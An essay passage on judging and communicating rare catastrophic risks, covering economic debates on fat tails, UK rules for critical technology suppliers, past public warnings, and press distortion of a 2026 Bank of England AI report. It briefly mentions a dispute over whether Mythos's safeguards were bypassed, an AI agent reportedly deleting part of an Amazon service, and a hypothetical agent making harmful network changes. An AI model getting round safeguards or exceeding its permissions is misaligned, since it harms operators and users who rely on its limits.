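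In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance creates fat tails. Because records contain few extreme events, an analyst cannot rule out that outcomes vary much more widely than they have so far. His model also assumes that the value of a little extra income rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Combined with fat tails, this assumption makes the expected harm infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Even when he put a finite value on survival, he calculated that a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe could justify giving up 83 per cent of consumption to avoid it.

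Weitzman wanted economists who leave out the extremes to justify doing so. He did not recommend spending everything on prevention, and warned against being either "overawed" or "underawed" by the theorem. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes that might deserve the same treatment, but considered climate change more worrying.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result needs very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) points out that, under these assumptions, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. If ruin is extremely but not infinitely bad, the result disappears. He also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of at least 15 per cent were common, occurring in 11 per cent of ten-year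 periods, but the largest falls were too rare to produce the infinite result at ordinary levels of risk aversion. That history contains no global catastrophe, so it is better evidence about national disruptions than about the end of civilisation.

Nordhaus still thought that extreme events, including financial meltdowns, deserved careful attention. He suggested checking whether a decision keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer events. For example, a planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. The planner can stop if adding rarer earthquakes hardly changes that distance, but if it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on the extreme events.

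A central bank deciding how much emergency cash to store could check whether the amount would differ for payment outages of a day, a week and a month. If a manual payment system could be running within a week, longer outages might not change the amount. The risk of human extinction should not change it either, because stored cash would do nothing to prevent extinction. An extreme outcome strengthens the case for a measure only if the measure makes that outcome less likely or less severe.

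### Preparing for the worst when probabilities are unknown

A decision-maker following the maximin rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied strictly to the £100 billion failure, the rule would justify paying up to £50 billion a year for the measure that halves the loss, because the cost and the remaining loss together would not exceed £100 billion.

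The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, based on John Rawls's work. He would follow the rule only when the threat is realistic, there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about what they would give up, and the worst outcome of the alternative is unacceptable.

Sunstein accepts that the rule can be rational but observes that precautions usually require giving up something people care about. A society that spent all it had on preventing a few catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for very serious hazards with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He also thinks that regulators rarely know nothing about probabilities. They can often say, for example, that a risk is between 1 and 5 per cent, and they can ask how much worse the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10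 million, banning it to avoid the loss makes little sense, even if the probabilities are unknown.

But Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He presents this as a judgement that cannot be derived from decision theory.

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a compromise that gives some weight to the worst estimate and the rest to the best. Without the £50 million measure, the expected cost of the supplier's failure is between £10 million and £1 billion a year. With it, the range is £55 million to £550 million, including the price of the measure. The measure is worth buying for anyone who gives the worst estimate a weight of more than one in eleven. The weight reflects how cautious the decision-maker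 is, so two governments can agree about the evidence and still choose differently.

### Precautions can cause harm too

Restricting AI can remove protection as well as risk. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, notes that AI helps lenders detect fraud and helps the operators of exchanges and payment systems spot anomalies. Breeden adds that AI helps defenders find weaknesses in software. Hurried patching can cause outages, but delay gives attackers time to study a published patch and exploit computers that lack it.

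Suppose a ban on AI in payment checks would eliminate the £100 billion failure but let through £200 million more fraud a year. The ban would reduce expected losses only if the annual probability of the failure were above 1 in 500. At 1 in 10,000, it would prevent an expected loss of £10 million a year but add £200 million in fraud. Keeping the AI and maintaining the older software as a backup might avoid most of both losses.

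Regulators can also limit a technology's use while they learn about it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial and use its results to approve or withdraw the system. In their economic model, this produces the best outcome for society. However, a trial can miss systemic risk, because an AI system may work well at one bank and still cause a crisis when forty banks use it.

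### Which measures depend on the disputed probability?

Many proposed measures are easier to justify because they would also prevent losses from failures unrelated to AI, such as faulty updates, fires and ordinary market panics.

| Measure | Does it help whatever the cause? | Cost | Does its value depend on the probability of an AI failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for critical suppliers | Yes, if the failure is at a supplier they cover | About £500,000 a year per supplier, plus setting up | Very little |
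| Trading halts | Yes for market crashes, no for outages | Uncosted; investors cannot trade during a halt | Little, except for a switch designed only for AI |
| Recovery arrangements | Yes, if the backup is separate | Uncosted; probably high for duplicate systems | Yes, for the most expensive versions |
| More capital and liquidity | Yes for losses and runs, but they cannot restart a service | Uncosted; may make lending dearer | Yes, for any extra amount required because of AI |
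| Diverse suppliers | Only if the suppliers do not share the fault | Extra contracts, staff and testing | Yes, where a second supplier is expensive |
| Tested manual fallback | Yes, if staff have the power and communications they need | Mainly staff time | Little for small drills, more for a full replacement |

On 10 July 2026, the UK Treasury used its powers over suppliers to the financial system to designate subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical third parties, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators can demand information from these suppliers, assess their resilience and enforce rules. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according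 to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis of the draft rules, estimates that each supplier would spend £660,000 to £930,000 at the start and about £500,000 a year after that. Four suppliers would therefore spend about £2 million a year. These figures are rough because only 12 suppliers gave usable answers to the cost survey. To cover the yearly cost at a probability of 1 in 10,000, the rules would need to prevent a fifth of the £100 billion loss.

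The UK's rules for critical third parties may pay for themselves even if they never prevent a systemic disaster. For 20 suppliers, the regulators estimated a net benefit of £5 million to £62 million a year from direct savings to financial firms. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected numerous financial firms, and the rules are meant to make such events less damaging.

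All four designated companies provide cloud services. In the five-bank example, rules for such companies would cover the shared cloud provider but might miss the AI vendors. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* reports that the Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers in total.

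Many markets already pause trading after a sharp fall, and Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that halts may need to cover more markets and happen more often as AI spreads. A halt gives people time to check whether the news justifies the fall, whether people or AI systems are selling. But it does not cancel the debts that force funds to sell, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. The market-wide "kill switch" for faulty AI that Breeden raised would be harder to justify as a general safeguard if it did nothing in a crash caused by people.

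Breeden compares recovery arrangements with deposit insurance, which lets customers reach their money when a bank fails financially. She asks whether there should be separate backups, whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic functions, and whether key firms should be able to rebuild their main systems from "bare metal", meaning on blank machines. Being able to rebuild would help after an attack, a bad update or a destructive mistake by an AI agent. She gave no costs. A complete duplicate of a large bank's systems might resemble the £50 million measure, while an agreement to make another bank's most urgent payments could be much cheaper.

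**Capital and liquidity.** Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and liquidity is the cash and easily sold assets that let it meet withdrawals. Cecchetti and colleagues think the most pressing task is to recalibrate the requirements for both, because AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and bank runs faster.

If the funds in the bond-fund example had to keep a larger buffer, owing at most three times their own money instead of four, each forced sale would be smaller and prices would fall by 2.5 per cent in total instead of 5. This holds whatever caused the first fall. Past crises are evidence for having some buffer, but how much to add for AI depends on the disputed probability, and the buffer costs money every year.

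Adrian warns regulators against policies that favour a few approved AI providers. But using more suppliers can make each bank's service less reliable. Suppose one supplier could serve every bank and would fail on 1 day in 1,000, or ten smaller ones could each serve a tenth of the banks and would each fail on 3 days in 1,000. With the smaller suppliers, each bank would have three times as many outages, but if the failures were independent, all the banks would almost never stop together. A bank that considers only its own customers would choose the large supplier, but a regulator might prefer the ten, depending on how much worse it is for all the banks to stop at once.

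**Manual fallback.** Breeden thinks it unrealistic for a person to approve every action by an AI agent. Staff also could not process a country's normal volume of payments by hand, but they could handle the most urgent ones, such as wages and hospital supplies. If 2,000 bank employees practised for two days a year at £250 a day, the drills would cost £1 million a year. They would pay for themselves even at a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year if they reduced the £100 billion loss by a tenth. The first drill would also show whether a reduction of that size is realistic.

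## How can a warning avoid both exaggeration and false reassurance?

An accurate warning describes a specific event, states how likely it is and how good the evidence is, and explains what would change that assessment. People more often judge a warning by what happened afterwards, which is a poor test when the event is rare, as three well-known cases show.

### Three warnings and what people knew at the time

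In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled one found in pigs. Tests suggested the virus had infected about 230 soldiers there. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. Vaccine takes months to make, so the government could not wait for an outbreak before ordering it. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

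The experts had called a pandemic possible. When Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg later reviewed the programme for the government, they found that the experts' private estimates of the probability ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent. But the health secretary had written to the White House budget director that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

No pandemic came, but health workers vaccinated about 45 million people from October. The government stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that struck roughly one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated. Ordering the vaccine was defensible on the evidence available in March, but starting the injections was harder to defend because by autumn nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for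 making both decisions at once, without planning to reconsider whether to start the injections.

In L'Aquila, in central Italy, officials made the error of reassuring people too much. Small earthquakes had shaken the city for months when a national commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009. According to the minutes, one seismologist called a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but would not rule it out. In a television interview, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, called the tremors a favourable sign because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims testified that official reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors that night, although they normally went outside after a tremor.

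A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. Two years later, appeal judges acquitted the scientists and cut his sentence from six years to two. His statement would have been wrong even if no earthquake had followed, because small tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely. An international commission later found that small tremors can raise the short-term probability of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more, although that probability usually stays below 1 per cent a day. Officials could have told residents that a destructive earthquake that week was unlikely but much more likely than usual, and that old masonry houses were dangerous.

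The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the new year brought only minor failures. Sceptics concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, since countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old software and could use repairs developed elsewhere. The date error also led a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome risk results.

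Comparing repaired and unrepaired systems of the same kind would help to settle whether the repairs were needed, but a company that finds a serious fault can hardly leave half of its machines broken. It can at least record each fault and what would have stopped working without the repair. A bank that removes a shared weakness from its AI tools should do the same, because otherwise a year without failures may later look like proof that the work was unnecessary.

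### Why one outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong

Suppose one analyst puts the probability of a payment outage next year at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. A minister thinks that one of them is right and has no reason to prefer either. If the year passes without an outage, the minister should still give the first analyst a chance of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) = 47 per cent

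of being right, because both analysts expected a quiet year. If the outage happens, the figure becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), or 99 per cent. The outage would be strong evidence against the lower estimate, but it would not prove that 10 per cent was correct, since 5 or 50 per cent would also fit.

A single outcome can refute only a claim of certainty. The health secretary's projection of a million deaths was wrong, but an expert who had put the chance of a pandemic at 20 per cent may have been right. Someone who says only that a disaster "may" happen can never be wrong, but gives listeners almost nothing to act on. It is fairer to judge a warning by whether it matched the evidence available at the time and whether its author revised it as new evidence arrived.

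### The Bank of England's July report and its headlines

On 7 July 2026, the Bank of England published a stability report with one chapter on investment in AI and another on the most advanced AI models, mainly their effect on cyberattacks. The investment chapter includes a hypothetical scenario in which investors lose faith in AI companies' profits. In the scenario, US shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, companies pay 3.5 percentage points more to borrow, and UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points.

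The second chapter has three scenarios. In the best case, defenders find and fix weaknesses in software faster than attackers can use them. In the middle one, large firms cope, but attacks on shared suppliers still disrupt several firms at once. In the worst, unfixed weaknesses pile up and a system-wide attack becomes more likely. The bank gives no probabilities for these scenarios. In all of them, it expects firms to update software much more often, which will itself cause errors and outages.

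News coverage changed some of these findings. The table draws on articles from Greece (Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*), Hungary (Világgazdaság's *Egész ország eshet a mesterséges intelligencia áldozatául*, 2026) and Romania (Antena 3's *Prăbușirea companiilor AI ar putea declanșa recesiunea globală*). It also includes articles from the Press Association (AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, 2026), Reuters (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*) and Hedgeweek (*Bank of England warns AI could become a growing source*).

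| The bank's report | The coverage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling share prices account for about 36% of the scenario's effect on UK GDP | Reporter.gr: about 36% of the effect "will come" from them | "Would" became "will" |
| UK banks were resilient in tests that covered a shock of this size | Világgazdaság, in its headline: Britain can no longer withstand this | A possible shock became a certain defeat |
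| UK GDP falls by 2.2 points if US shares fall by 45% and companies' borrowing costs jump | AJ Bell: a "sharp" correction could cut GDP by "as much as" 2.2 points | The condition vanished, and one scenario's result became an upper limit |
| The 2.2-point fall is in UK GDP | Antena 3, in its headline: a collapse of AI companies could trigger a global recession | A British estimate became a global warning |
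| Separate chapters cover investment in AI and cyberattacks | Milliken and Seers: AI is "a growing threat to financial stability" for both reasons | Two risks merged |
| Cyber and operational risks have increased significantly | Hedgeweek, in its headline: AI "could become" a growing source of risk | "Has" became "could" |

The body of the Hungarian article describes the scenario fairly but leaves out the banks' test results, so readers could not tell that the headline was wrong. The Press Association article mentions that UK lenders are resilient, but its readers also needed to know how far shares would have to fall. Investors call a 10 per cent drop a correction, while a 45 per cent drop is close to what US shares lost after the dot-com bubble.

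The reporter was not at fault for the missing probability, since he asked at the press conference how likely the 2.2-point fall was (Bank of England, 2026). Breeden replied that there was "a huge amount of uncertainty" and gave no figure.

Leaving out a condition can also make a risk look smaller. In the bank's scenario, the markets for US and UK government debt keep working, and the bank says the consequences could have been more serious if they had come under pressure. A reader who isn't told this could mistake 2.2 points for the worst possible result.

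The press conference also produced a more complicated error. In his opening remarks, *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (Bailey, 2026), the bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, discussed share prices and cyber risk separately. A Daily Mail journalist then called the two a "double whammy", and Bailey made it a "triple whammy" by adding the way financial firms use AI. He also gave three reasons why share prices might fall: investors might have overvalued AI, adoption might be slow, and not every company could be a winner.

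Reporter.gr, Antena 3 and Világgazdaság all presented versions of those three reasons as the triple threat, leaving out cyberattacks and firms' own use of AI. The Greek and Romanian articles both relied on Politico, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

An accurate article can still mislead if the qualification comes last. The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns* implies that there will be another crisis. Readers learn only in the final paragraph that the bank is not predicting that AI will trigger one. Taaffe-Maguire's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Sky News, 2026) begins with a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and AI companies' opaque debts, and ends with the finding that the system has remained resilient. The Bank of England's own online summary puts resilience first.

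A short summary can still be accurate. UK Finance (2026), a trade association, summarised the cyber chapter in one sentence, saying that the risk is not new but that advanced AI could change its speed, scale and economics. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported both the banks' resilience and the Bank of England's uncertainty about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

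News reports and commentary overstated other warnings from the bank in similar ways. In October 2025, its Financial Policy Committee said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. O'Donnell (2025) wrote in GB News's *Bank of England warning* that markets were "due" one, and the headline of TechRadar's *Alarms bells ring as Bank of England warns of ‘sharp market correction’* included the phrase "when AI bubble bursts". After the bank's December report, Tax Research UK published a commentary titled *The Bank of England is warning a financial crash is coming* (2025).

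In August 2026, Bailey told G20 finance ministers that markets were vulnerable to a "potentially disorderly correction". Bernama's *Bank Of England Governor* described this as a possible global downturn, and the Workers Revolutionary Party's *Bank of England boss warns of global economic collapse* (2026) described it as a collapse. These examples show how a warning can change when it is reported, but measuring how often this happens would require a random sample of articles.

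AI shares fell later in July. According to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, the bank found that investors had amplified the fall by unwinding positions and repaying debt, but that the fall had not spread to core markets. The bank kept its warning. The episode neither confirmed nor refuted the July scenario, which assumes a much deeper fall across the whole US market.

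### Who gains from exaggeration or reassurance?

Lack of space explains some of these changes, but the people who pass on a warning also have their own interests. News outlets need readers, and editors often write the headline after the reporter finishes the article. Campaigners can use an official warning as evidence for a cause. The Workers Revolutionary Party, for example, presented Bailey's letter as a warning about the capitalist financial system.

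Regulators have reasons both to exaggerate risks and to play them down. The public is likely to blame them more for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes, so they may list every risk and avoid numbers that could embarrass them. But a frightening statement from a central bank can start a panic, and regulators also have policies to defend. On the day of its July report, the Bank of England proposed loosening a limit on large banks' borrowing. When a journalist from The Times asked whether this could lead to another crisis, Bailey pointed to the banks' resilience. The stress tests support him, but readers should check those tests rather than rely on his assurance.

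An AI company can advertise a model by warning how powerful it is, and may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. It can also play down a danger to avoid regulation or lawsuits. Even when its figures are accurate, it can choose which ones to emphasize. The bank reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had used its Mythos model to identify 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. The first number would make a more dramatic headline, but some of those possible weaknesses may be false alarms.

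Independent testing can reduce the need to trust any of these groups. Bailey described a dispute about whether someone had got around Mythos's safeguards. He wanted technically expert bodies with the authority to settle such questions, and suggested Britain's AI Security Institute as a model. A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in the answer, but that interest suggests what to check. Readers can ask a company for its failed tests when it offers reassurance, and ask a campaigner who warns of disaster for the evidence against one.

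### Should worried people soften their warnings?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that many people who share his concern mislead listeners by softening it. For example, someone who thinks the danger is substantial might say that even a very small chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Listeners will conclude that the speaker considers the chance very small. Soares thinks speakers should state their real view plainly and without embarrassment.

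He does not ask everyone to cause as much alarm as possible. People who expect humanity to avoid disaster by changing course can say so, as long as they make clear that they think the present course leads to disaster. He also argues that the softened warning may be less persuasive as well as less honest, because people learn to ignore appeals that combine a tiny chance with enormous stakes, as scams, prophecies and conspiracy theories often do.

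Soares overstated part of his case when he wrote that almost nobody who has studied the issue thinks the danger is really small. Some informed sceptics put it at about 1 per cent or less, as did the median superforecaster in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Critics can cite such overstatements to dismiss the rest of an argument.

People who worry about overclaiming fear that it will make others trust them less in a real emergency, and weather forecasting offers some evidence for this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Those forecasters had not exaggerated, so the study does not directly measure the effect of exaggeration. But if honest false alarms reduce trust, confident predictions that fail probably do at least as much harm. Speakers also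 gain little from false precision, since experiments with official statistics found that adding a range reduced trust only slightly.

Overclaiming can also direct money to the wrong safeguards. A minister who hears that "AI threatens the banks" might require them to hold more capital, which would help if AI shares collapsed but would not restart a payment system after a cyberattack. A minister who believes that disaster is certain may see no point in cheap precautions against ordinary outages.

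Both sides object to a gap between what speakers believe and what they say. They differ over what to do when a belief goes beyond the evidence others can check. Soares gives priority to the speaker's sincere view. A central bank has to be more careful, because it speaks for a committee and its words can move markets. An individual can state both the belief and the limits of the evidence, for example by saying, "I think this is likely, but the published evidence shows only that it is possible." By Soares's standard, people who think a danger is remote should also say so, even if a more alarming statement would win support for a precaution they favour.

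### The parts of an accurate statement

A complete statement about a rare failure answers nine questions. The table applies them to the bank's share-price scenario.

| Part | Question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens? | Investors lower their expectations of AI companies' profits, and share prices fall, starting in the US |
| Scale | How bad is it, and for whom? | US shares fall by 45% and UK GDP by 2.2 points |
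| Period | When could it happen, and how long would it last? | It starts in the near term, and shares fall for six quarters |
| Conditions | What else has to be true? | Companies' borrowing costs jump, the dollar falls, and government debt markets keep working |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? | None given |
| Confidence | How good is the evidence for that judgement? | No rating, though Breeden spoke of great uncertainty |
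| Evidence for | Why might it happen? | Share prices are high, a few companies dominate the market, and investors have borrowed more |
| Evidence against | Why might it not? | AI companies have continued to report good earnings |
| What would change the judgement | What should people watch? | AI's abilities, the pace of adoption, construction of data centres and access to finance |

The bank had good reason to omit the likelihood, because a stress test does not estimate one, but it could have explained that beside the 2.2-point figure. Bailey said in his opening remarks that the risk of a sharp correction "remains high", without defining "high" or giving the size of the correction. Antena 3 and Reporter.gr both put that remark directly after the 2.2 per cent fall in GDP. A reader could easily conclude that such a fall was highly likely, which the bank never said.

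### Three claims rewritten

The nine parts can turn a slogan into a claim people can check. The likelihoods in these rewritten versions are judgements, not measurements.

Someone who says "AI will crash the banks" could mean that banks will go bankrupt, that their shares will fall or that payments will stop. Each needs different evidence, so the writer has to choose one:

> By the end of 2028, attackers using AI could stop several large UK banks from making payments for at least a day. They would have to exploit a weakness in software or a supplier that the banks share, and the banks' backups would have to fail. The evidence does not show that this is more likely than not, and it is too limited for a more exact estimate. Confidence in this assessment is low. AI models have completed multi-stage attacks on small company networks in tests, but nobody was defending those networks. Banks can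 also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and there is no record of an attack like the one described here. The estimate would rise if an AI model succeeded in a test against a well-defended network, and fall if the banks restored payments within hours in a drill.

The Bank of England cited these tests in July. In November, it reported that the most advanced models had become more capable since then, so a writer who repeats this statement should look for newer tests.

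A headline could be "AI-assisted attack could halt payments at several UK banks, though none has yet". It includes the event and one piece of evidence against it but omits the date and the two conditions, so readers cannot tell that a separate, working backup would prevent the outage.

The claim "it has never happened, so it is speculation" joins a fact to a conclusion that does not follow from it. A blackout that starts with data centres is a good example, because the first step has already happened:

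> No sudden loss of data-centre demand is known to have caused a large blackout. Before 2031, such a loss could cut off power to at least a million people in North America if it happened when voltage was already high and too few power stations could lower it. Nobody can give a reliable probability, because grid operators cannot predict how most data centres will behave. Confidence is high that large losses of demand will happen again, but low about whether one will start a blackout. In July 2026, a fault in Virginia removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand, more than twice as much as a similar fault in 2024. The grid recovered within minutes both times. The concern would decrease if tests showed that data centres stay connected through voltage dips, and increase if operators struggled to contain a loss.

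If a minister has time for only two sentences, an adviser could say, "Data centres in Virginia have repeatedly dropped off the grid without causing a blackout. We don't know how likely a blackout is, but we can find out whether the sites would stay connected next time." This warning includes what has happened, what is unknown and what can be checked, and it rightly avoids calling these events AI failures. But it omits that the effect of a disconnection depends on the state of the grid at the time, so the minister might assume that future disconnections will be harmless because past ones were.

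"AI may pose risks" is true of almost any technology. To make it useful, the writer has to name a system and a way it could fail:

> Within three years, an AI agent with permission to change a mobile network's settings could cut off most of a national operator's customers for a day. The agent would have to make an untested, harmful change that engineers could not quickly reverse. This is probably less than 5 per cent likely for any one operator, because outages this large are rare whatever the cause. Confidence in this estimate is low because few operators can prove that their AI stays within its limits. A staff mistake caused such an outage at Rogers in Canada in 2022, and an AI agent reportedly deleted part of a minor Amazon service, although Amazon blamed access settings. Most operators still require people to approve risky changes, and no agent is known to have cut off a national network.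 The estimate should rise if operators drop that requirement and fall if they show they can quickly undo an agent's changes.

The headline could be "AI agents could cut off a mobile network if nobody checks their changes". It includes the danger and the main precaution, but leaves out the probability and the fact that the probability applies to one operator. The world has hundreds of mobile operators, so this is much more likely to happen to at least one of them than to the reader's own.
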